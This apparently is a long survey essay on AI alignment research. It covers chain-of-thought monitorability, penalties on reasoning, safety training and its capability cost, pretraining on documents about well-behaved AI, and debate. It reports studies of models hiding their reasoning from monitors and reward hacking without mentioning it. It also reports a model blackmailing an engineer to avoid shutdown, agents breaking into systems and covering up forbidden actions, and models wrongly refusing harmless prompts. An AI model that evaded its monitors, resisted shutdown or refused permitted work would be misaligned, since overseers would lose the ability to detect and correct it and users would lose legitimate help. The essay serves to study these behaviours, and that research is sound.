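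If each layer counts as one step, a model with 100 layers can carry out at most 100 steps in sequence before it writes a token. Each token it writes becomes input for the next pass, so with 500 tokens of reasoning it can carry out up to 50,000 steps in sequence. But any sequence longer than 100 steps has to pass through the written tokens at some point. Written reasoning therefore lets the model solve harder problems, and it puts part of the computation for those problems in text that a person or another model can read.

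*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak et al., 2025) adds another reason for optimism, which is that models struggle to keep information out of their reasoning even when told to. This is only a tendency, though, and nothing in a model's design guarantees it.

The link between the two benefits is weakest when a model can do a task without written reasoning. Planning a complicated fraud might take many written steps, but deciding to agree with a user takes almost none, so a model can do it without leaving a trace in the text. Larger or better-trained models can also do more in a single pass, so they need written reasoning for fewer tasks.

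Monitoring also becomes less reliable when developers reward the reasoning text itself. If training rewards only the final answer, the model keeps using a chain of thought because it helps reach that answer, and earns no reward for making the reasoning look good. Once a grader scores the reasoning, the model can earn reward by writing text that the grader scores highly. Process supervision scores reasoning on purpose, so it conflicts somewhat with monitoring. Rewarding only the answer can have a similar effect, because the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, and what it learns about one can carry over to the other.

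Researchers have measured both the faithfulness and the monitorability of chains of thought. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Monitorability is a weaker requirement, met if a reader can use the text to predict or detect what the model does. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, argues that most practical purposes do not require faithfulness. For example, a monitor can catch cheating if the text reveals it, even without a full account of the computation.

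### Tests of faithfulness

Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early set of tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They had an assistant answer multiple-choice questions from eight benchmarks, then cut its reasoning short, inserted mistakes, reworded it, or replaced it with filler, and checked whether its answer changed. If the answer stayed the same whatever they did, the reasoning had probably not determined it.

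The results varied a lot between tasks. Removing the reasoning changed more than 60% of answers on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but fewer than 10% on three tests of mostly simple science. Filler text brought no improvement, as Wei and colleagues had found with dots. On most of the tasks, larger models produced less faithful reasoning than smaller ones, probably because they could more often get the answer without it. A model might also write out a correct explanation that it did not need, which the test would wrongly count as unfaithful.

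Reasoning models, which learn to use a long chain of thought through reinforcement learning, also often leave out what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic asked two of these models each question twice, once normally and once with a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favored option A or a note saying that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. When the hint made the model switch to the suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

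The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Both models mentioned hints less often on a harder set of questions. More reinforcement learning on mathematics and code at first raised how often hints were mentioned, but the rate leveled off at 28% on the easier questions and 20% on the harder ones.

Chen and colleagues also trained models in artificial settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned the reward. The models learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of questions, but in most of the settings they mentioned doing this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. A developer who looked for reward hacking by reading the reasoning would have missed nearly all of it.

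However, these experiments test the chain of thought where a model needs it least, because copying an answer from a hint doesn't take a long computation. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), by Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, repeated the idea with hints that a model had to work out before it could use them. The models then did show the relevant reasoning. Together, the two studies suggest that monitoring is much better at catching complicated misconduct than simple misconduct.

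### Larger models and more training

In December 2025 OpenAI published a broader set of tests, covering 24 environments. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes three kinds. Some change one thing in a task and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning why the model's behavior changed. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions and check whether the monitor can tell which one the model used. The rest check whether the monitor can predict some property of the result, for example that the model cheated on a coding task. The main score is

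**monitorability = (share of real cases the monitor flags) × (share of other cases it clears)**

A monitor that flags 90% of real cases and clears 80% of the others scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25.

Most leading models were fairly easy to monitor. In almost every setting, reading the chain of thought worked much better than watching only actions and answers, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor. The worst result was on a test of sycophancy, where monitorability was very low. That fits the idea that a model can flatter someone without having to think about it in writing.

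OpenAI tracked two of its largest reinforcement learning runs and found no material loss of monitorability, and some gain in the early steps. The subtitle of *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also describes training on checkable answers as spontaneously aligning a model's reasoning. Other work has found that training harmed monitorability, and *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* calls the earlier evidence inconsistent.

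Model size had a clearer effect on how easy models were to monitor. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, gave each the same reinforcement learning, and compared them at equal capability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could roughly match the capability of a larger model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the differences.

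In March 2026 OpenAI tested whether 13 models could control what they write in their reasoning, since a model with that ability could in principle hide something (*Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*). Each of more than 13,000 tasks paired a problem with an instruction about the reasoning text, such as using only lowercase letters. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often noticed that they were failing but still did not comply. Larger models had somewhat more control, while longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced it. In one small open model, control fell more than tenfold during training. The result was reassuring, although following such instructions is only a stand-in for hiding a bad intention.

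It did not last long. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the start of September 2026, reported lower monitorability than for earlier models. The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the card at length. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, control over the text had risen sharply:

| Model | Instructions about the reasoning text that it followed |
|---|---|
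| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Korbak, who worked on the problem at OpenAI, reported that control increased during Astra's reinforcement learning, whereas it had decreased in earlier models. Google had already released a model with high control. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control than any other current model, but nobody knew this when it came out because the test did not exist yet.

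Astra became better at evading monitors that read only its reasoning. Monitors that also saw its actions still worked reliably, and OpenAI uses that kind. When Astra had to solve an extra mathematics problem that required written working, such a monitor always noticed the working. OpenAI concluded that the risk may be largely limited to misconduct that needs no chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* disputes this, arguing that written reasoning can help with a harmful task without revealing that the task is harmful. The mathematics test does not rule this out, because the monitor was looking for the working itself.

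It therefore matters how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Redwood Research tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks. Without a chain of thought, GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes, and that time had doubled roughly every year since 2019. Since GPT-4, the equivalent time with a chain of thought has grown about twice as fast. At those rates, the length of the tasks models can do would grow 4-fold in two years without a chain of thought and 16-fold with one. Models would rely even more on written reasoning for their hardest work, but they would also be capable of more misconduct without it.

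Astra may already be well above this trend. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra's silent ability on mathematics at about 30 minutes, but warned that some test questions might have been in the training data, which would inflate the estimate.

OpenAI attributed Astra's lower monitorability to a jump in intelligence and denied that direct pressure on the chain of thought or a change of architecture was responsible. *Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that capability explains part of the drop, but argues that the drop is too large and sudden for capability to explain all of it. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gave some support to both accounts. It found that base models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning, as can models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on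 text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI called both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

The December 2025 finding that reinforcement learning did little harm was probably right for the models OpenAI tested, but it did not carry over to the next generation. The improvement in base models may be the harder problem. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that better text prediction consistently increases what models can do without writing out their reasoning. Pretraining aims to improve text prediction, so ordinary progress in capability reduces models' need for readable reasoning.

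### Penalizing what a model writes

In earlier experiments, researchers added a monitor's judgment of the chain of thought to the reward, which penalized agents for writing that they planned to cheat. A little of this training made the agents more capable and better behaved, but too much led them to hide their intentions and still cheat at a significant rate.

In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* described a similar result from a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally also covered the model's written reasoning. Over the run, the model's open discussion of hacking, measured by its use of related terms, fell by 61%, but features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

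A rough calculation shows how misleading the first figure could be. For every 100 hacks at the start of training, about 11 were silent and 89 were mentioned. If the 26% increase applies to hacks themselves, there would have been 126 by the end, of which about 46 were silent and 80 were mentioned. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. Most of the 61% drop would then come from the model using fewer of the telltale words when it did discuss a hack, so judging the training by those words would have made it look like a success.

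In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking about as often. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, though it comes from one small run.

Such accidents have happened at other companies. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the chain of thought in some of its reinforcement learning, and concluded that the effect on monitorability was unlikely to be substantial. An outside reviewer wrote in Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the added concern. Anthropic has also disclosed an accident of this kind. A small amount of training pressure on the chain of thought evidently doesn't always do visible damage, but companies can apply it without noticing, even when their policy forbids it.

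A model's reasoning may become less monitorable even when graders never see it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies flawed rewards as a separate cause.

Some pressure on the chain of thought might help instead. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They use mutual information, which for a prompt x, a chain of thought c and an output y is the average of

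**log p(y | x, c) − log p(y | x)**

Here p(y | x) is the probability of the output given only the prompt, and p(y | x, c) is its probability given both the prompt and the reasoning. If the reasoning raises the output's probability from 10% to 80%, the difference in log probability is log 8, or about 2.1. If the reasoning has nothing to do with the output, the difference is zero. Training uses no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy one. Bakker and Anwar tried this method on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable for different reasons, and monitorability improved in all three. The formula alone does not require reasoning that people can understand, since a private code could be just as informative. It is not yet known how well the method would work in a leading model under heavy reinforcement learning.

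### What readable reasoning costs

Compared with a model that answers immediately, a reasoning model has a large negative alignment tax, because it is far more capable and overseers can read much of its reasoning. In 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, outside investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought to work out what had happened.

But nearly all developers now use reasoning in their most capable models. They choose whether to keep that reasoning readable, and keeping it readable gives up some capability compared with letting it become less readable.

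Making a model's reasoning easier to monitor can take more computing. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for the extra computing, and possibly a small loss of capability, that a developer accepts by running a smaller model for longer in place of a larger one. Users may also wait longer for an answer. Asking the model follow-up questions about its work also improves monitoring but takes more computing, so a developer can reserve it for suspicious cases. The monitors themselves use computing too, and TNW reports a figure of 20% for OpenAI's monitoring of its own systems.

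Developers who choose not to penalize bad reasoning also give up a useful training signal, since doing so can improve both capability and behavior at first. OpenAI has committed to not applying such pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models. The unedited reasoning may then contain things the company does not want users to see, and if the company hides it, customers and outside researchers have less to check. Training for readability can also slightly reduce performance, as DeepSeek found when it rewarded R1 for keeping to one language.

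Keeping reasoning readable may reduce capabilities most by limiting a model's architecture. Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, which processes the same text several times before writing the next token. In the example of the 100-layer model, going through the layers twice would allow 200 sequential steps before the model had to write anything. The technique reportedly improved Astra's performance. When researchers expressed alarm, Pachocki said that the depth of OpenAI's current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The company believes that the effect on monitorability has been small. A developer that wants readable reasoning has to limit depth at some point, even if greater depth would make its models better.

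Keeping reasoning readable seems to have sacrificed little capability so far, because leading models still depend on written reasoning for difficult work. The sacrifice will grow if deeper architectures turn out to be much more efficient, and a company that avoids them could then fall behind one that does not. For this reason, several OpenAI researchers have called for a shared standard among the laboratories. OpenAI has promised not to accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but the system card does not specify the limit.

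## Training models on written principles and good conduct

Developers can teach a model the rules so that it does some of the checking itself, instead of only reading its reasoning for violations. The methods range from grading answers against a short list of principles to training on millions of invented documents about AIs behaving well. Laboratories have mostly claimed that such training reduces both harmful answers and wrongful refusals. That is a better trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness, and it makes an assistant more pleasant to use, but it isn't a gain in mathematics or coding.

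### From labels to rules the model knows

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022 to reduce its dependence on human labels for harmlessness. A model criticized and rewrote its own answers according to a written list of principles, the "constitution", and Anthropic trained it on the rewritten versions. A model then judged which of two answers fitted the principles better, and these judgments replaced crowdworkers' harmlessness judgments in RLHF. Anthropic claimed that the resulting assistant was harmless and explained its objections to harmful requests instead of giving evasive answers.

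OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) identifies a limitation of this approach. In both RLHF and Constitutional AI, developers use the written rules only to produce training labels, and the model never sees the rules themselves. It has to work out from many examples where the boundary lies. OpenAI's alternative teaches a reasoning model the text of the rules and trains it to think about them before answering. The training has four steps:

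1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. It gives the model safety-related prompts with the relevant rules included in the instructions, and collects the model's reasoning and answers. A reward model that can see the rules filters out the poor ones. OpenAI then deletes the rules from the instructions.
3. It fine-tunes the model on what remains. The model sees a prompt with no rules attached, followed by reasoning that cites them, so it has to learn what the rules are.
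4. It applies reinforcement learning, in which the same reward model scores the answers.

The training doesn't require people to write example answers by hand. In OpenAI's main example, a user writes to o1 in a simple letter-substitution cipher, asking how to take payments for a pornographic website without the police being able to trace them. The user also tells o1 not to show the decoded message. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the request, identifies the trick, and compares the request with the policy on helping people break the law. It then refuses.

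The third step trains the model directly on reasoning text, so the model could learn to mention the rules whether or not they determine its answer. This is a drawback for anyone who relies on reading its reasoning.

OpenAI claimed that o1 "achieves a Pareto improvement on both under- and overrefusals", meaning that it answered fewer harmful requests and also refused fewer harmless ones. o1 resisted more jailbreaks in StrongReject than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, without refusing more of the harmless prompts in XSTest. But unlike the other models, o1 could reason at length before answering, so this comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the safety training.

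OpenAI described the result as an example of how better capabilities "can be leveraged to improve safety". It did not claim the reverse, that the safety training made o1 more capable, which would be a negative alignment tax. The method is also a more direct explanation for o1's resistance to jailbreaks, which AE Studio had cited as evidence for rewarding each reasoning step.

### Safe completions

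Deliberative alignment still taught models to choose between complying and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can fail. When a user asked OpenAI's o3 for the electrical details of igniting a pyrotechnic material, phrased as an engineering problem, the model answered in full. When the request began by asking how to light the material at a distance, o3 refused, although the information was the same. Its decisions depended more on the user's apparent intention than on the danger of the answer.

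For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward so that it depended on the answer. One reward model scores how well the answer complies with the safety rules (*s*), another scores how helpful it is (*h*), both from 0 to 1, and the final reward is

**r = h × s**

Suppose a user asks something that could serve a good or a bad purpose. With invented scores, the possible answers might compare as follows.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
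|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous details | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| General explanation without the dangerous details | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |

A bare refusal is safe but earns little reward, so the model learns to help as far as the rules allow. Both reward models receive only the prompt and the final answer, so training does not reward the reasoning text at this stage.

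OpenAI compared the new method with refusal training by training two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's rules, compared the two versions' answers to prompts about illicit behavior. They judged 90% of answers safe with the new method and 87% with refusal training. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%. The new version also produced a third fewer answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe. Comparing GPT-5 with o3 gave similar results, but those models differ in many other ways.

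Automatic graders' results for the controlled pair were more mixed. The new version did slightly worse than the old one on openly malicious requests for illicit help, though its mistakes tended to be less severe. Its helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. That scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score and credits safety advice or alternatives, so a model that refuses more constructively will score higher. Helpfulness gains on benign and ambiguous prompts were small but statistically significant.

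OpenAI's announcement, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, claims only that the method improves both safety and helpfulness "compared to refusal-based training", and the experiment supports this. Because the baseline is another safety method, the result shows only that safe-completion training reduces capability less than refusal training does. Showing that it improves capability would require a comparison with a version of the model that had no safety training, on a wider range of tasks than safety-related prompts.

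### The safety tax in reasoning models

Outside researchers have more often measured how safety training affects performance in mathematics and science. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful questions with refusals. Every example in one dataset, DirectRefusal, had the same one-line chain of thought, "I should not answer this question!", while the examples in the other, SafeChain, contained long reasoning about why the model should refuse.

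| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training had made the model much more capable and much less safe. DirectRefusal removed nearly all the harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before reasoning training. A plausible explanation is that training on a thousand examples with only one line of thinking made the model think less about everything. SafeChain lowered the model's reasoning score by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of harmful questions.

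SafeChain had reported that its data could improve reasoning on some benchmarks. Huang and colleagues found losses on all three benchmarks they used. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so its fall from 40% to 30% amounts to three questions, but scores on the other two fell as well.

The result also depended on how well the data matched the model. SafeChain's reasoning came from a DeepSeek model, and a 32B model from DeepSeek lost only one point on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, after training on it. LIMO-32B lost 8 points after the same training, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

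Short reasoning may not always be the problem. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites another study in which safety data with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off. Huang and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning on a finished model, and they acknowledged that their results might not apply to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning to make R1 more helpful and harmless while continuing to refine its reasoning.

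Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, tested something closer to that. After a short stage of fine-tuning, they used reinforcement learning on a mixture of harmful prompts, mathematics, coding and other problems. For harmful prompts, a grader rewarded the model for assessing the danger in its reasoning, keeping harmful content out of both reasoning and answer, making the two consistent, and offering useful advice. They also adjusted the safety gradient *g*_safe whenever it conflicted with the reasoning gradient *g*_reason:

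**g̃_safe = g_safe − ( min(0, ⟨g_safe, g_reason⟩) / ‖g_reason‖² ) g_reason**

If the inner product is negative, the formula removes the part of the safety step that would harm reasoning. If it is positive, the correction is zero, so any benefit to reasoning from the safety step remains.

By their main measure, this nearly eliminated the tax. The table shows averages over safety tests and over five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge. It includes STAR-1, an outside adaptation of deliberative alignment, for comparison. *STAR-1* (2025) describes writing safety policies based on those of leading AI companies, having DeepSeek-R1 reason about prompts with the policies in view, and keeping 1,000 examples.

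| Model | Safety average | General average |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, before safety training | 44.0 | 65.5 |
| With STAR-1 data | 82.8 | 61.5 |
| With SAVeR² | 92.8 | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B, before safety training | 65.8 | 73.4 |
| With STAR-1 data | 87.2 | 68.7 |
| With SAVeR² | 94.3 | 73.8 |

The small gain at 14 billion parameters and the slightly larger one at 1.5 billion could have come from the mathematics and coding problems in the training rather than from the safety data, so they may not be negative taxes. Sun, Liu and colleagues define the tax so that it can't fall below zero, and they do not claim that the safety data improved capabilities.

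The 7B model got worse in two ways that their averages don't show. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, fell from 39.8 to 33.7. It also wrongly refused 48% of prompts across three sets of harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, compared with 5% for the original model. Training on harmless examples reduced this to 22%, while the safety average on two benchmarks fell from 99 to 96. Much of the loss had moved from mathematics to refusals, so a researcher who tested only reasoning would have missed it.

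### Documents about well-behaved AIs

Pretraining text contains a great deal about AI, including stories about machines that deceive people and seize power. *Alignment Pretraining* tests whether this text teaches models to behave the same way. The study trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. About 1% of one model's training text consisted of invented documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and behaves well. The test described similar situations and offered two actions, one of which would help an AI gain resources or avoid being shut down.

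The ordinary base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with the added documents. The team had based the documents on those test questions, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions with no matching documents. Removing text about AI helped less, lowering the rate on the first set of questions to 31%. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the added documents still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

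The team claimed a "minimal safety tax", meaning a small loss of capability rather than an improvement. Average scores on seven capability tests fell by 2 to 4 points. When the documents appeared throughout training, scores on ARC-Easy, a school science test, fell from 85% to 74%. When they appeared only in the last tenth of training, scores fell by 2 points on ARC-Easy and 6 on MMLU, but rose by 2 on the GSM8K mathematics test. The team had the resources for only one run of each kind, so some of these differences may be chance.

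OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a test of the same documents on a model the size of o4-mini. One version was trained on about 230,000 documents in which AIs behaved well, another on as many in which AIs behaved badly, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason through reinforcement learning, without any safety training. They did not differ significantly on GPQA or on Codeforces programming problems, so the earlier loss of capability had disappeared.

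Most of the safety benefit had disappeared too. On the original multiple-choice questions, the versions still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller. In realistic conversations, the version trained on text about good AIs and the one trained on text about bad AIs behaved about equally well, and somewhat better than the version trained on neither. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, the versions did not differ significantly on average. On one test of concern for human welfare, the version trained on text about badly behaved AIs scored best.

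OpenAI suggested that training a model on text about alignment failures of any kind might make those failures more noticeable to it, helping it learn good behavior more efficiently. It also warned that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and it did not test other kinds of document. Still, the experiment is a reason to doubt that an intervention that takes little compute in a small model will have the same effect in a large one after heavy training.

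### Rewarding good conduct

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, got better results by rewarding good conduct directly. The OpenAI team wrote realistic conversations that test honesty, willingness to admit uncertainty, openness to correction, fairness and concern for people's welfare, and mixed a small amount of them into ordinary reinforcement learning. The comparison is one of the stricter ones in the field because the baseline started from the same model and used the same amount of computing.

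The trained model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered deception, reward hacking, harmful advice and similar failures. If the training had no effect, scores would have risen on about half the benchmarks by chance, though many of the benchmarks measure related things and so are not independent tests. Training on health conversations alone also reduced deception and reward hacking outside that domain, and training with no health or science conversations still improved health answers.

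The gains partly withstood attempts to undo them. Prompts to adopt a harmful character lowered the model's scores less than the baseline's, while prompts encouraging good health answers worked equally well on both. The model also resisted fine-tuning on bad medical advice, but the comparison model in that test had received no reinforcement learning, so the resistance may not come from the beneficial traits.

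The improvement in health answers is the closest result to a capability gain from this kind of training. The model made fewer confident medical errors and did better against standards written by physicians. An answer that admits uncertainty or is careful about a patient's safety would also score well on such tests, so some of the improvement may come from good conduct rather than better medical knowledge. The reported gains do not extend to mathematics or coding.

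A few good examples help less when the rest of the training encourages bad behavior. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on greatest-common-divisor problems. In some of these, the user proposed an answer, always a correct one, and the model confirmed it. The model improved at mathematics, but it also began to confirm users' wrong answers, even about medicine and capital cities. In another experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, which made it misbehave on other subjects.

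Mixing about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers into Qwen's training data did not stop the broader misbehavior. Giving those examples more weight reduced it, but the model then learned its main task less well. That task was giving bad medical advice, a stand-in for a narrow skill that developers might want, so the trade-off doesn't prove that a useful skill would suffer as much.

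Azarbal and colleagues compared seven methods and found a trade-off throughout. In the medical experiment, one of the best methods penalized the KL divergence between the trained and original models' answers to the good examples. In the mathematics experiment, one of the best removed conflicting gradients, though the results varied a lot between runs. The kind of example also mattered, since only examples about greatest common divisors stopped the model from flattering users on that topic.

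### Why the results differ

| Work | Model | Safety training | Baseline | Effect on usefulness or capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Similar to o4-mini | Reinforcement learning within full post-training | Same model with refusal training | More helpful in 53% of comparisons, less in 30% |
| OpenAI, on midtraining | Size of o4-mini | 340 million tokens of documents | Same model without them | No significant difference in science or coding |
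| *Alignment Pretraining* | 6.9B | Documents, about 1% of training text | Same model without them | Average down 2 to 4 points |
| Huang and colleagues | 32B | Imitation of 1,000 refusals | Finished reasoning model | Average down 7 or 31 points |
| Sun, Liu and colleagues | 7B | Reinforcement learning mixed with reasoning problems | Finished reasoning model | Average down 0.7 points |

Laboratories and outside researchers often measure different things. OpenAI's favorable results for deliberative alignment and safe completions concern refusals and the helpfulness of answers to sensitive prompts, while Huang and colleagues measured performance in mathematics and science. A model could easily improve on OpenAI's measures and get worse on Huang's, so both reports could be right.

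The baselines also differ. OpenAI compared safe completions with an older safety method that itself reduced capabilities. Huang and colleagues compared their models with one that had just been trained to reason and had received no safety training since, so their comparison measured any capability loss in full.

The way developers add safety data probably matters most. OpenAI starts from a model trained for helpfulness and has enough computing power and data to continue training it on a broad mixture. Academic teams usually fine-tune a finished model on a small, narrow dataset, which tends to make the model forget earlier skills, whatever the dataset's subject. When Sun, Liu and colleagues left out the reasoning problems, the 7B model scored lower on both mathematics and coding, and its safety did not improve.

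Model size explains less than one might expect. Huang and colleagues' 32B model lost either 7 or 31 points, depending only on the training data. In the SAVeR² experiments, the effect of safety training on MMLU scores showed no clear trend with size. Scores changed by −1.4 points at 1.5 billion parameters, +1.8 at 7 billion, −3.1 at 14 billion and −1.3 at 671 billion. MMLU is also the only general test reported for the largest model, and MMLU scores can stay almost level while other abilities fall sharply, as happened with Llama3.1-8B-Instruct.

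QA-LIGN, which also relies on written principles, reported a gain in mathematics, but a rival method trained for longer roughly matched it. This is weak evidence that methods of this kind improve capabilities. There is fairly strong evidence that they strike a better balance between harmful answers and wrongful refusals.

### How far the good conduct reaches

A better balance on familiar prompts is less valuable if the model behaves badly in situations its training did not cover. Anthropic found this problem in Claude 4, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, with no examples of Claude acting as an agent with tools.

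Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples, similar to the tests, in which the assistant resisted temptation. Misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained the ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate audits. This made the method risky, because it hid the problem from the test without doing much to fix it.

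A different set of examples worked as well with 3 million tokens as the first set did with 85 million. In each one, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Claude wrote the examples and, in the final step, rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, now a long description of Claude's intended character. Without that rewriting, the misbehavior rate was 19%. The model trained on the rewritten answers also did best in a broader audit, although nothing in its training resembled the blackmail scenario.

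Anthropic also trained on invented documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. The result is more encouraging than OpenAI's with midtraining, but the two do not directly conflict, because the documents differed, as did the amount and kind of later training. Anthropic's documents described Claude's own character and values, while OpenAI used scenarios about other AIs.

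The lesson about narrow training also held for a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had trained it on scenarios similar to the tests, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received this training.

These methods have not solved the problem. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. In another project, where AI agents designed alignment training, Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

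Pachocki describes similar weaknesses at OpenAI. He writes that rewarding a model for following a written specification works well in the average case but depends on how many situations the training covers. Shaping a model through its pretraining data can fail under pressure, because a model that later learns to achieve very hard objectives may adapt its good principles to fit them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, they followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that violated the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere.

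## Debate, critique and checkable answers

Whether developers train a model on preferences, reasoning steps or written principles, someone or something has to judge its answers, and raters sometimes approve wrong answers that are persuasive. To help the judge, researchers have proposed having two models argue for opposing answers, having one model look for faults in another's work, or training a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check. Such methods are called scalable oversight, meaning supervision that still works when a model knows more than its supervisor.

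Debate can make a judge more accurate without making the models more capable. For example, if two models have read a story and argue about it in front of a judge who hasn't, the judge may get more answers right even though the models learn nothing. The models improve only if developers then train them on the better judgments, which most studies don't do.

### Debate before a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two agents to debate a question in front of a person. The agents take turns making short statements, and the person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

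In theory, a debate can reduce how much the judge has to check. Suppose an answer depends on two claims, each of which depends on two more, and so on for ten levels, ending in 1,024 basic facts. If the opponent picks the claim it thinks is false at each level, the judge has to check only one fact. Irving and colleagues made this precise with an analogy to complexity theory. A judge with limited (polynomial) time who examines answers directly can settle questions in the class NP, where a correct answer has a short proof. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger.

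Real debaters are imperfect, and later researchers identified an "obfuscated arguments" problem, in which a debater defends a false answer with reasoning so long and complicated that the honest opponent can't give a short, clear rebuttal.

In the original experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. The debaters saw the whole image and chose which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

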